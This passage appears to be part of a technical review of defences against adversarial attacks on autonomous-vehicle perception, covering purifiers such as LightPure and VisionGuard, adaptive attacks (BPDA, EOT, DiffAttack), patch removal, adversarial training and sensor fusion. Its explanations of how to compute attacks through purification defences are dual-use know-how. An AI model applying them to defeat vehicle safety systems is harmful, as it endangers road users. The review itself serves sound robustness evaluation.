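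Denoising remained popular as a defence for vehicles. In *Countering Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles Using Denoising Techniques*, Kloukiniotis, Papandreou and colleagues (2022) reviewed the field and classified defences for road scenes. In *Denoising Autoencoder-based Defensive Distillation as an Adversarial Robustness Algorithm*, Badjie, Cecílio and Casimiro (2023) used an autoencoder to clean the training images of a traffic-sign classifier, in case an attacker had planted manipulated ones. They trained and tested it on the same two attacks, FGSM and its iterated version. More recently, *AMRM-Pure* uses masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden patches of an image from the visible ones. Perturbations disturb the relations between patches, and the method adjusts the image to restore those relations.

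### How LightPure rebuilds an image

The EU project GuardAI, which also compared detection boxes with segmentation labels, produced LightPure, a purifier for road segmentation. Aris Lalos, who co-wrote the 2022 review, helped develop it. Khalili, Park and colleagues published an unrelated purifier of the same name in 2024, which uses a diffusion model and runs on mobile devices.

The design assumes that perturbations mostly affect high frequencies, meaning edges, fine texture and speckle, and leave the coarse shapes of the scene intact. *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* supports this, having found that the damage tends to grow with frequency. As Pikoulis and colleagues describe it, LightPure searches for the image $X_r$ that minimises

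$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|X_n - X_r\|^2 + \lambda R(X_r) + \gamma Q(X_r).$$

- $X_n$ is the attacked image. The fidelity term $\tfrac{1}{2}\|X_n - X_r\|^2$ keeps the result close to it, which discourages the purifier from inventing scenery.
- $R$ is the learned term. A small convolutional network supplies it, after training on what fine detail should look like.
- $Q$ is the wavelet term. A wavelet transform splits an image into a coarse version and details at several scales, and $Q$ favours images in which few of these details differ from zero.
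- $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ set the weight of the learned and wavelet terms.

LightPure handles the three terms in turn, using two auxiliary images, $U$ and $Z$. Round $k$ begins with a weighted average of the attacked image and the two auxiliary images:

$$X_r^{(k+1)} = \frac{X_n + \beta Z^{(k)} + \beta U^{(k)}}{1 + 2\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, all three values of a pixel have equal weight, so 0.60, 0.54 and 0.51 average to 0.55. Every round includes the attacked image, which keeps the result close to that image.

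The wavelet update then shrinks the details. It transforms the new estimate, applies a soft threshold $\tau$ to each detail coefficient $c$, and transforms the result back to give $U^{(k+1)}$:

$$\text{Soft}(c, \tau) = \text{sign}(c)\cdot\max(|c| - \tau,\, 0)$$

The simplest wavelet describes two neighbouring pixels by their mean and half their difference. Pixels of 0.52 and 0.48 have a mean of 0.50 and a half-difference of 0.02. A threshold of 0.03 removes the difference, and both become 0.50. At a strong edge between 0.90 and 0.10, the half-difference only shrinks from 0.40 to 0.37, so the edge survives. But a worn lane marking may differ from the road by as little as a perturbation does, and the threshold then erases it too.

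The last update addresses this problem. The small network $\mathcal G_\theta$ processes the estimate and restores texture and boundaries according to their surroundings:

$$Z^{(k+1)} = \mathcal G_\theta\big(X_r^{(k+1)}\big)$$

LightPure repeats the three updates for a fixed number of rounds, whereas a conventional optimiser would repeat them until the image stopped changing. It treats each round as one stage of a feed-forward network, a technique called deep unrolling. Developers can then train the stages together, and each stage still has a known purpose. LightPure adds less than 0.5% to the parameter count of the segmentation model it protects.

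### The results on road images

Pikoulis and colleagues tested LightPure on BDD100K, a large collection of real driving recordings. The perception model, YOLOP, marked the drivable area and lane lines, and its parameters stayed fixed. Under strong PGD attacks that limited the change to each pixel value, LightPure raised mIoU by up to 167% for the drivable area and up to 27% for lane lines, compared with the attacked model without a purifier. The trend was similar when the attack instead limited the overall size of the perturbation.

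Relative gains are hard to interpret without the starting score. A gain of 167% could take mIoU from 0.30 to 0.80, which may be usable, or from 0.10 to 0.27, which is not. Because mIoU cannot exceed 1, the attacked drivable-area score must have been below 0.38 where the gain was largest. The smaller gain for lane lines may reflect a higher starting score rather than a worse repair. If the mean includes the background and lane lines cover 2% of the image, a model that finds no lines still scores about 0.49, which leaves less room for improvement.

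The choice of attack limits the result more than the choice of score does. GuardAI computed the perturbations against YOLOP alone and then passed the finished images through LightPure. This represents an attacker who knows the segmentation model perfectly but does not know that a purifier protects it. GuardAI lists stronger white-box attacks, further black-box attacks and more driving datasets as future work.

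### Diffusion purification and VisionGuard

A diffusion model learns to turn noise into an image by removing a little noise at a time. To purify an image $x$, the software first adds a moderate amount of random noise $z$,

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha}\,z,$$

and the model then removes it step by step. Here $\bar\alpha$, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the original remains. The hope is that the noise drowns the perturbation, and that the model then rebuilds an ordinary, unattacked image. More noise hides more of the perturbation but also more of the scene.

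If pixel values run from −1 to 1, a change of 8 steps out of 255 is about 0.063. With $\bar\alpha = 0.9$, the change shrinks to 0.060 and the noise has a typical size of 0.32, about five times as large. However, in a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values with weights of equal size, the effect of an optimised perturbation grows with $n$, while the typical effect of the noise grows only with $\sqrt n$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the perturbation's total effect is still about ten times that of the noise. In this simplified model, adding noise does not hide the attack, so any protection has to come from the denoising steps or from the attacker's inability to predict the noise.

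*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) attributed much of the protection to random values that attackers cannot predict. When attackers knew these values in advance, the purifiers showed little ability to remove perturbations.

VisionGuard, GuardAI's diffusion purifier for drones and other small devices, cuts denoising steps from a typical 1,000 to as few as 30 by sampling with DDIM, which can skip steps, instead of the standard DDPM. Pikoulis and colleagues also trained a smaller version to imitate the full model's noise predictions. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that the classifier labelled correctly. APGD-T is an automated, targeted variant of PGD.

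| Defence | Clean | FGSM | PGD | APGD-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8 | 12.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training | 86.0 | 60.1 | 54.2 | 49.6 |
| DDPM purifier | 87.2 | 78.6 | 83.1 | 84.6 |
| VisionGuard | 89.8 | 68.5 | 82.4 | 85.6 |
| Smaller VisionGuard | 80.6 | 51.2 | 63.6 | 70.5 |

These images are small and have one label each, so the scores are a poor guide to how well a defence would work when every pixel of a road scene must be labelled. In a separate test on aerial photographs, VisionGuard raised accuracy under PGD from 0% to 63.0% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 87.1% to 70.9%.

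The table also shows that FGSM did more damage to both versions of VisionGuard than the stronger iterated attacks, even though it takes only a single step. One likely explanation is that the researchers computed the attacks against the classifier alone. Iterated attacks fit a perturbation closely to the classifier, and a purifier may disrupt that fit more easily than it removes FGSM's cruder perturbation. The GuardAI report does not specify whether the researchers included the purifier when computing the CIFAR-10 attacks.

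### Attacking the purifier and the model together

A purifier $g$ in front of a perception model $f$ forms a larger model, $f(g(x))$. An attacker who knows both can optimise the image against the combination. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss $J$ is

$$\nabla_x J\big(f(g(x)), y\big) = \left(\frac{\partial g}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_z J\big(f(z), y\big)\Big|_{z = g(x)}.$$

The gradient on the right shows which changes to the purified image would worsen the model's output. The matrix in front converts these into changes to the original image that remain after purification. PGD then works as before.

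The two-pixel wavelet example shows how such an attack can succeed. The threshold removed a half-difference of 0.02. If the attacker brightens both pixels by 0.02, only their mean changes, so the threshold removes none of the change. LightPure's learned network might still correct some of it. But the observation that perturbations mostly affect high frequencies comes largely from attacks on unprotected models, and an attacker who knows about the wavelet step has good reason to use lower frequencies.

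LightPure's published design puts few obstacles in the way of an attacker who computes gradients through the defence, because it has a fixed number of rounds and no random step. A coefficient below its threshold passes no gradient back, but the coarse content of the image does. The DriveGuard autoencoder is also an ordinary network, so an attacker can compute gradients through it too. LightPure's small size suits it to a car, but also means that an attack on it takes little compute. Its developers would need equally little to run an adaptive test.

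### Gradients that are missing or random

Some defences seem to resist white-box attacks because the attacker cannot obtain a useful gradient. The defence may contain an operation with no derivative, such as rounding. It may also transform the image at random, or run through so many steps that the gradient vanishes or explodes. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed that this apparent resistance is often due to a weakness in the test.

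When $g$ has no usable derivative, the attacker can run the real purifier forwards but substitute the derivative of a simpler function on the way back. This is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). A purifier should change a clean image very little, so the simplest substitute is a function that leaves the image alone:

$$\nabla_x J\big(f(g(x)), y\big) \approx \nabla_z J\big(f(z), y\big)\Big|_{z = g(x)}$$

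Each step is slightly wrong, but over many steps the errors often matter little.

For a random purifier, the attacker averages the gradient over several runs with different random values $r_1, \dots, r_k$. This is expectation over transformation (EOT):

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r\big[J(f(g_r(x)), y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x J\big(f(g_{r_i}(x)), y\big)$$

The result is a perturbation that works for most random draws, so the attacker does not have to predict the actual one.

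Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obstructed gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. The accuracy of PixelDefend, a purifier based on a generative model, fell from a claimed 46% to 9% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy with JPEG compression and several other image transformations fell to 0%. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) reported a similar pattern for AI agents that read web pages. An adaptive attack cut accuracy from 40.0% to 8.3% with JPEG compression, and from 39.6% to 12.1% with added noise.

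Athalye and colleagues also listed signs of obstructed gradients. One is that a single-step attack succeeds more often than an iterated one, as happened with VisionGuard on CIFAR-10. Another is that a black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack, even though the white-box attacker has more information.

VisionGuard was tested against BPDA combined with EOT, on photographs of faces that a classifier sorted by whether the person was smiling. Its accuracy was 78.4%, compared with 55.7% for the DDPM purifier. Pikoulis and colleagues attribute the difference to VisionGuard's deterministic denoising, which "effectively masks the gradient landscape" and makes BPDA ineffective. This explanation is a reason to doubt the score, because if BPDA failed due to a poor substitute gradient, an attacker could compute the true one, and deterministic steps make that easier. *Shared Vulnerabilities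 in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) gives another reason, which is that the usual BPDA substitute suits JPEG compression and smoothing, which change an image little, whereas diffusion purifiers substantially change even clean images.

### Stronger attacks on diffusion purifiers

*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that DiffPure, the best-known diffusion purifier, originally scored 70.64% on CIFAR-10 under attack. *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) lowered that score to 46.88% with the same perturbation limit of 8 brightness steps out of 255.

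An attacker normally stores every intermediate calculation to compute a gradient, but for hundreds of denoising steps these would exceed a graphics card's memory. Kang and colleagues therefore stored only the image after each step and recalculated the rest one step at a time. The gradient also tends to shrink over this many steps, so they added a second goal of pushing each partly denoised image away from its counterpart in the noising phase. This gives the attack useful guidance at the intermediate steps.

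The attack also worked on larger pictures. On ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, it lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-50 classifier behind DiffPure from 40.9% to 28.1%, with a perturbation limit of 4 steps out of 255. On CIFAR-10, accuracy with DDPM-based purification fell from 75.0% under BPDA to 54.7% under this attack. GuardAI measured 83.1% under PGD for a DDPM purifier with the same classifier architecture. The perturbation limits and other settings may differ, but the gap suggests that GuardAI's attacks were fairly mild.

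Tests of this kind take a lot of computation. In *Keep It Real* (2025), an attack through an entire nine-step diffusion purifier left a worst-case accuracy of 14.1%. It ran for two days on two high-end graphics cards, each processing 16 images per day. That amounts to about 64 images, of which nine would have been classified correctly under attack.

Low-frequency attacks have done even more damage. *TARO* (2026) tested diffusion purifiers against DiffBreak, a 2025 attack that favours smooth changes resembling natural image content. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.0% with two standard purifiers, including a version of DiffPure. This result is not directly comparable with the 46.88%, because DiffBreak keeps the image perceptually similar to the original instead of limiting each pixel's change. LightPure may also be vulnerable to such attacks, since its wavelet step acts mainly on high frequencies.

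### The defenders' replies

One response is to train the purifier on attacks. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* proposes training the diffusion model with adversarial perturbations, so that it learns to remove them and relies less on randomness. *ADBM* (2024) also adapts the diffusion model to purification. Its developers considered earlier tests of DiffPure insufficient, so they used exact gradients, many random draws and many attack steps. TARO's own purifier kept substantially more accuracy than the standard ones under DiffBreak. These tests are better than those most earlier purifiers faced, but DiffPure also looked robust until other researchers developed a stronger attack.

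Defenders can also argue that the attack is too slow, since at 16 images a day nobody can compute a fresh perturbation for every frame of live video. Athalye and colleagues reject this kind of argument because slowing the attacker's calculation does not make a defence more robust. For a moving car, speed still matters if the attacker must respond to each new frame. It matters much less if one pattern, prepared in advance, works on many images, as adversarial patches do. The argument also does not help a small, fast purifier.

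Sahu and colleagues, who developed the detector AD², argue that an attack through the air would need very precise patterns of sound or electromagnetic interference to evade it, and that background noise would disturb these patterns. This is plausible, but they did not test it. Background noise would also offer no protection against malicious software inside the vehicle.

### Purification on a driving task

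In *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) report the most informative recent test on a driving task. They attacked MapTR, a model that draws lane dividers and road boundaries from six cameras, on nuScenes driving recordings. They compared PGD, a roadside adversarial patch and their own method, MIRAGE, which searches for realistic changes to the scene, such as shadows or a wet road surface, that mislead the model without altering the road layout.

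MapTR found an average of 8.14 road boundaries per clean scene. The table shows how many it found under attack, with and without three ways of cleaning the images.

| Attack | No defence | JPEG compression | Median filter | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2.28 | 5.45 | 7.01 | 6.99 |
| Adversarial patch | 6.58 | 7.61 | 7.93 | 7.89 |
| MIRAGE | 3.44 | 4.35 | 5.12 | 4.97 |

The median filter restored 81% of the boundaries lost to PGD, slightly more than DiffPure, a far larger system. No defence restored more than 36% of those lost to MIRAGE. Without a defence, MIRAGE caused a simple path planner to cross a real road boundary in 52% of cases. The planner also crossed one in 24% to 28% of cases in two groups of unattacked recordings, which the researchers had selected because MapTR made its worst errors on them, so the attack aggravates an existing weakness.

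None of these attacks was adapted to the defences. MIRAGE got past the defences because its images already look natural. A purifier makes an image look more like an ordinary road scene, which can include a shadow across the road. DiffPure did better when MIRAGE was used to create false boundaries, removing 78% of the extra detections. In a small trial on a closed road, rough hand-made copies of the patterns also shifted the model's predictions in the intended direction.

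Nan, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *NAPPure* that most purifiers assume the attacker has added something to each pixel value. Blur, occlusion and distortion do not work this way, and they found existing purifiers much less effective against these changes.

The good results against PGD in the table may not hold against an attacker who accounts for the filter. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to reduce accuracy to 0% for defences including JPEG compression. The tests of the other learned defences for driving listed here also lack an adaptive attack.

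| Defence | Researchers | Attacks in the test | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveGuard | Papachristodoulou and colleagues | Random noise, lines and blank regions | No |
| Traffic-sign autoencoder | Badjie and colleagues | FGSM and iterated FGSM | No |
| AD² detector | Sahu and colleagues | Blur, interference strips and ghost objects | No, left for future work |
| LightPure | Pikoulis and colleagues | PGD against YOLOP alone | No, stronger white-box tests planned |

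### Defences against patches

Removing a patch differs from removing a faint perturbation because a patch covers only part of the image but can change those pixels by any amount. Many defences therefore locate the patch and paint over it. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences on images of people, using 94 types of patch. The task was to find people whom a patch was meant to hide, which is also relevant to automated driving, although the images were not specifically road scenes.

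Average precision for detecting people was 30.7 out of 100 without a defence. It rose to 76.5 with NutNet, which uses an autoencoder-like generative model to find the patch, and to 76.1 with PAD, which uses a large segmentation model. With DIFFender, which uses a diffusion model, it reached 56.2. The defences helped less against patches designed to look natural, such as pictures of dogs, but these patches were also weaker attacks even without a defence.

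Adaptive attacks substantially weakened many of the defences. SAC, which segments the patch, was easy to bypass, but PAD was largely unaffected. DIFFender withstood these attacks better than NutNet. Zheng and colleagues attribute PAD's resistance to its complex segmentation model and DIFFender's to randomness, both of which make gradients hard to use. Athalye and colleagues would treat these explanations as reasons to develop a stronger attack, much as DiffAttack followed DiffPure. In real scenes with printed patches, PAD also tended to mistake people for patches and remove them.

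Certified defences avoid this contest because they come with a proof that no patch within stated limits on number and size can defeat them. A real attacker need not respect those limits. The certified defence ObjectSeeker was also less accurate than NutNet against a single patch from one strong attack, with an average precision of 69.2 compared with 87.4 when both were used with the YOLOv3 detector.

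GuardAI has its own patch remover, SaliSAM, which needs no training. It finds the parts of the image that most strongly activate the detector, uses a general segmentation model to outline them, and fills them in. On a standard set of pedestrian images with one patch each, it recovered 85.8% of the successfully attacked images, against 78.1% for an earlier method, Saliuitl. With two patches per image, it recovered 81.6%, against 83.7% for Saliuitl. The tests varied the number and shape of the patches but not the attacker's knowledge of SaliSAM.

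### Adversarial training

The main alternative to purification is to change the perception model itself. In adversarial training, developers attack the model throughout its training and teach it to give the right answer anyway:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} J(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that most increases the current model's loss, usually with PGD. The outer minimisation adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to reduce that loss. With seven PGD steps, each update needs about eight forward-backward passes instead of one. For segmentation, every attacked training image also needs correct labels for all its pixels.

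Pikoulis and colleagues object to this cost and to the method's weaker protection against kinds of attack not used in training. Athalye and colleagues note that training on attacks that cap the change to each pixel gives only limited protection against attacks that cap a different measure of change. The method also lowers accuracy on clean images, from 93.8% to 86.0% in GuardAI's CIFAR-10 comparison.

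Adversarial training has held up better under scrutiny. In their 2018 study, Athalye and colleagues found that the method of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and they saw no sign that it obstructed gradients. DiffPure kept almost the same accuracy, 46.88%, under DiffAttack with essentially the same limit on each pixel, although the classifiers and attacks differed. In GuardAI's table, adversarial training appears far behind the diffusion purifiers, at about 50% to 60% against 69% to 86% for the full VisionGuard. Much of that lead could disappear if the attacks included the purifier. In the 2018 tests, adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained model did not make it more robust.

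Purification has still not been compared with adversarial training for road segmentation. GuardAI compared LightPure with two diffusion purifiers, DiffPure and the one-step OSCP, but not with an adversarially trained YOLOP. Attacking LightPure and YOLOP together, and the adversarially trained YOLOP under the same perturbation limit, would show which defence keeps more of the drivable area correctly segmented.

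## Tests of fusion as a defence

A second sensor can reveal a camera attack when its data conflict with the image, or it can replace the camera until the image is reliable again. In most tests, researchers switched off the camera or added noise to its images, and fused perception often kept much of its accuracy. Few researchers have tested sharp, plausible but false images, which are harder to handle because the software must also determine which sensor is wrong.

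### Comparing LiDAR with the image

To compare the two sensors, software calculates where each LiDAR point would appear in the image. A point $X$ metres to the right of the camera, $Y$ metres below it and $Z$ metres ahead appears at pixel

$$u = f\frac{X}{Z} + c_u, \qquad v = f\frac{Y}{Z} + c_v,$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels and $(c_u, c_v)$ is the image centre. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a point 20 metres ahead, two metres to the right and one metre below appears 100 pixels right of the centre and 50 pixels below it. The calculation requires the exact position and angle of the LiDAR relative to the camera. An error of one degree moves the points by about 17 pixels, which is the full width of a pedestrian 30 metres away.

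The software can then compare labels with geometry. Where the segmentation model labels road, the LiDAR points should lie nearly flat. If they rise a metre and a half above the road surface, the model has probably missed an obstacle. If the model labels a car where the points lie flat, the car may be a picture or a false insertion.

Papandreou and colleagues (2021), in *Deep multi-modal data analysis and fusion for robust scene understanding in CAVs*, combined such a check with a network that segments camera images. They added layers to the network to make it more resistant to adversarial noise. To find inconsistencies, they extracted features from the 3D data and projected them into the segmented image. This is late fusion, because the network finishes labelling the image before the comparison begins. They tested the method under several types of noise on KITTI, a collection of recordings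 from a car with cameras and LiDAR, and called the results promising.

Kamal, Kyrkou and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Solution for Securing Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, reported results for a closely related design from the CARAMEL project, in which a denoising network cleans the image before DeepLab segments it. Under PGD attacks at strengths of 2, 4 and 8, IoU was 0.69, 0.53 and 0.17 without the denoiser, and 0.74, 0.72 and 0.72 with it. The paper does not specify whether the attacks took the denoiser into account.

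When the denoiser cannot repair the image, the system takes its final result from LiDAR alone. PointRCNN, the network that finds objects in the point cloud, detected 78.7% of cars and 72.1% of cyclists but only 54.4% of pedestrians. A car relying on PointRCNN would therefore miss many pedestrians even with an intact LiDAR. Kamal and colleagues reported no score for the combined system and no false-alarm rate for the comparison between sensors, so their figures support the denoiser more than the fusion.

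*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), a study of mirrors that hide real objects from LiDAR or create false ones, warns against automatically discarding objects that only one sensor detects. In low light, a camera can miss a real obstacle that LiDAR detects clearly. The researchers also mounted a thermal camera on their test vehicle. Where LiDAR detected a phantom vehicle, the thermal image showed the same temperature as the surroundings. This is useful extra evidence that the vehicle is false, although a real car that has been parked for hours might also show little contrast.

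### Weighing contradictory evidence

Software can also combine the sensors according to how confident each model is. Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical framework for uncertain evidence, allows a model to leave part of its confidence unassigned, as "unknown". Suppose the camera model gives 0.9 to road and 0.1 to unknown for one pixel, while the LiDAR model gives 0.8 to obstacle and 0.2 to unknown. Multiplying each pair of values gives four products:

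| | LiDAR: obstacle 0.8 | LiDAR: unknown 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Camera: road 0.9** | Contradiction, 0.72 | Road, 0.18 |
| **Camera: unknown 0.1** | Obstacle, 0.08 | Unknown, 0.02 |

Dempster's rule discards the contradiction and divides the other products by their sum, 0.28, which gives road 0.64, obstacle 0.29 and unknown 0.07. Road gets the highest value because the camera model was slightly more confident, even though the rule discarded almost three-quarters of the total.

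If the designer has reason to doubt the camera, the software can reduce the camera's weight before combining the sensor values. Halving the weight lowers the camera's value for road to 0.45 and raises unknown to 0.55. The same rule then gives obstacle 0.69, road 0.14 and unknown 0.17. Halving the LiDAR's weight instead gives road 0.84 and obstacle 0.06. The conflict between the sensors is identical in both cases, so choosing which weight to reduce requires other information, such as readings from a third sensor or a test of the camera itself.

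Deregnaucourt, Laghmara and colleagues (2025), in *A Conflict-Guided Evidential Multimodal Fusion for Semantic Segmentation*, developed a method called ECoLaF that sets the weights automatically. For each pixel, it measures how far each sensor's output lies from the others, averages these conflicts, and sets the weight of sensor $i$ to

$$\alpha_i = \sqrt{1 - \text{Conf}_i^2}.$$

With only two sensors, each conflicts equally with the other, so both receive the same weight. For the example above, with 25 possible classes, the formula gives each sensor a weight of 0.61. The result is road 0.39, obstacle 0.30 and unknown 0.31. This is more cautious, but road still ranks first. An attacker who makes the camera model confidently wrong can therefore still make the wrong class rank first when there are only two sensors.

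A third sensor changes this. Suppose a radar model assigns 0.6 to "obstacle" and 0.4 to "unknown". The camera now conflicts with both other sensors, while LiDAR and radar each conflict strongly only with the camera. ECoLaF's formula lowers the camera's weight to 0.65 and leaves the others at almost 0.9. The combined value for "obstacle" is 0.72, compared with 0.53 if all three sensors kept their full weight.

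However, a fusion rule that gives less weight to a sensor that disagrees with the others can suppress the only sensor that has detected a person. ECoLaF was tested on MCubeS, a set of real street images with labels for materials such as asphalt, glass and the human body. Each scene has a colour (RGB) image, a near-infrared image and two images of how the light is polarised. Of the four, only near-infrared detected human bodies when used alone, with an IoU of 14.3%. Adding one of the polarisation images raised this to 21.0%, but using all four images lowered it to 4.8%. Deregnaucourt and colleagues explain that the other sensors agreed on the same wrong classes.

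### Tests with a missing camera

Deregnaucourt and colleagues simulated a failed sensor by replacing its image with zeros, without retraining the model. They tested on the MCubeS dataset and on DeLiVER, a synthetic driving dataset with colour, depth, LiDAR and event-camera images. An event camera records only changes in brightness. The comparison model, CMNeXt, uses mid-level fusion. The table shows mIoU in percent.

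| Model | MCubeS, all sensors | MCubeS, no colour image | DeLiVER, all sensors | DeLiVER, no colour image | DeLiVER, no depth image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMNeXt | 51.5 | 5.1 | 53.0 | 40.4 | 20.5 |
| ECoLaF with DeepLabV3+ | 45.7 | 41.7 | 46.4 | 40.4 | 22.8 |
| ECoLaF with SegFormer | 49.9 | 33.3 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 31.7 |

On MCubeS, CMNeXt collapsed without the colour image, while ECoLaF with DeepLabV3+ lost only four percentage points. Much of this robustness came from the weighting, since the same ECoLaF model without it scored 21.6% when the colour image was missing. The trade-off was lower accuracy when all the sensors worked.

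ECoLaF had no such advantage on DeLiVER when the colour image was missing, because CMNeXt relied mainly on depth there. A fusion model can depend almost entirely on one sensor, and the training data influence which one. Developers therefore have to remove each sensor in turn to find the one the model depends on.

Liao, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Multi-modal Semantic Segmentation under Sensor Failures*, did this for five fusion models on DeLiVER. The models scored 66% to 68% with all the sensors, 57% to 60% with three-quarters of the colour data missing, and 51% to 58% without the colour image. With LiDAR alone, every model scored below 3%. These scores are not directly comparable with those in the table, because DeLiVER's validation images are easier than its test images.

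The collapse with LiDAR alone is weak evidence about how much information LiDAR provides, since PointRCNN detects most cars from it. The five models had learned to combine all four inputs and then received zeros for the other three. DeLiVER's simulated depth image also gives the distance across the whole scene, so the models had little to gain from learning to use the sparser LiDAR points. Losing the colour image could reduce performance far more in a real car without a comparable depth sensor than it did in these tests. The car's developers would need to train a model for the loss of the colour image to rely on LiDAR as a replacement.

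A black image is also an unusually easy failure to handle, because software can recognise it immediately and a model that estimates its uncertainty should give a high estimate. Neither study used false images designed to produce a confident wrong answer.

### Tests in bad weather and noise

Fog and darkness damage an image gradually, so a fusion model can benefit from adjusting the weight it gives each sensor to suit the conditions. In *CAFuser*, Brödermann, Sakaridis and colleagues (2025) trained a network to describe the weather and light in the camera image with a short list of numbers, called a condition token. They trained the token to match a written description of the scene, such as a rainy night with a wet road. The token guides how the model combines the colour camera with LiDAR, radar and an event camera.

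The simplest version turns the token directly into one weight per sensor. On real recordings, the average weights changed as follows.

| Conditions | Colour camera | LiDAR | Event camera | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 68% | 19% | 8% | 5% |
| Foggy night | 48% | 27% | 18% | 7% |

The main version uses the token to steer attention, so it can favour different sensors in different parts of the image. Its panoptic quality, which measures how well a model labels pixels and separates individual objects, was 59.7 out of 100, compared with 55.7 for the camera alone. LiDAR accounted for three of the four points gained. At night the model scored 57.3, compared with 49.7 for the best earlier fusion method.

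In ordinary bad weather, adding sensors helped much more than changing their weights. The simplest version scored 59.4, while giving all four sensors equal weight scored 59.1.

CAFuser calculates the token from the colour image, so an attack on the camera can also affect how much weight the camera receives. Unlike fog, a small adversarial perturbation leaves a sunny street looking sunny, so the camera could keep most of its 68% weight while causing wrong labels. An attacker might even optimise the image to raise that weight. Brödermann and colleagues did not test attacks, and Liao and colleagues list CAFuser among the methods not tested with missing or noisy sensors.

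GuardAI tested infrared as a fallback on DroneVehicle, a set of paired colour and infrared images taken from drones. Pikoulis and colleagues added random noise to both images and ran an object detector on each. When two boxes overlapped with an IoU of at least 0.5, the software kept one of them; otherwise it kept both. The report describes the kept box as the colour detection in one passage and as the infrared detection in another.

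| Images used | Precision | Recall | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 60.2% | 59.8% | 0.320 |
| Infrared | 66.5% | 91.2% | 0.453 |
| Both | 51.8% | 93.3% | 0.465 |

Infrared alone provided almost all the improvement. For every 100 real objects, the precision and recall imply that infrared found about 91 and produced 46 false boxes. Combining the images found two more objects but raised false boxes to about 87, because the fusion rule keeps nearly every unmatched detection from either sensor.

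The test also assumed that every image was under attack, so it does not show how much the fallback would worsen performance in normal driving, or whether the software could detect when to use it. Kamal and colleagues described a possible trigger for DriveGuard that compares the camera image with its reconstruction. This trigger recognised attacks with more than 97.5% accuracy on 1,000 attacked images, but the test included no unattacked images, so it could not measure false alarms.

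### Restoring LiDAR with the camera

Fusion can also repair a sensor's data before perception begins. *TriFusion-AE* (Neogi, 2025) uses an autoencoder to restore damaged LiDAR data with help from camera images and a written description of the scene. Here the camera helps correct the LiDAR, rather than the reverse. One network estimates depth from the images, and another turns the text into numbers. The autoencoder then uses its LiDAR features to retrieve matching information from both, weighting depth and text equally.

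Neogi compared it with a plain LiDAR autoencoder on a small part of nuScenes. The table shows the mean squared error of the restored data, so lower is better. The LiDAR values range from −255 to 255.

| Damage to the LiDAR data | Strength | Plain autoencoder | TriFusion-AE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 1 | 156 | 206 |
| Random noise | 60 | 4,081 | 3,762 |
| FGSM | 5 | 163 | 204 |
| FGSM | 60 | 3,710 | 279 |
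| PGD | 5 | 159 | 205 |
| PGD | 70 | 659 | 245 |

The extra inputs made weakly damaged data about 30% worse and helped only when the damage was strong. Neogi's theory predicts that they should always help. If $V_L$ is the squared error of the LiDAR data and $V_P$ that of the estimate from images and text, and the errors are unrelated, the best weight for LiDAR and the resulting error are

$$\alpha^* = \frac{V_P}{V_L + V_P}, \qquad \text{error} = \frac{V_L V_P}{V_L + V_P} < V_L.$$

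This holds only if the weight matches the actual errors. With $V_L = 1$ and $V_P = 4$, LiDAR should have a weight of 0.8, and the combined error is 0.8. If an attack raises $V_L$ to 16, the best weight falls to 0.2 and the error rises to 3.2. Software that keeps the old weight has an error of 10.4. A method must therefore estimate a sensor's reliability during the attack, which is the same problem as in the Dempster–Shafer example.

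The PGD results are also weaker evidence than they appear. The attack started from random noise within the allowed limit and then took 40 steps of 0.01, so it could move each value by at most 0.4 from its starting point, even when the limit was 70. At high strengths, the test mainly measured resistance to random noise. This would explain why single-step FGSM did much more damage to the plain autoencoder at strength 60 (3,710, compared with 549 for PGD).

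All the attacks targeted LiDAR, while the camera images and the text stayed clean. If an attacker corrupted the images instead, TriFusion-AE could introduce false depth from them into a correct point cloud. If a network used LiDAR to repair images, the LiDAR could supply the shape of a missing car but not its colour or whether its brake lights were on.

### Tests with a deceptive camera

In *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) ran the most relevant test of fusion with a manipulated sensor input. Their object detector for KITTI received a colour image, a depth map from LiDAR and a depth map from a stereo camera. They attacked one input at a time with ten steps of PGD.

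Their defence is based on finding the odd one out. A small network compares the features from the three inputs and estimates the probability $o_i$ that input $i$ is under attack, along with the probability $o_4$ that all three are clean. The detector then uses

$$z = o_1 e_1 + o_2 e_2 + o_3 e_3 + o_4 e_4,$$

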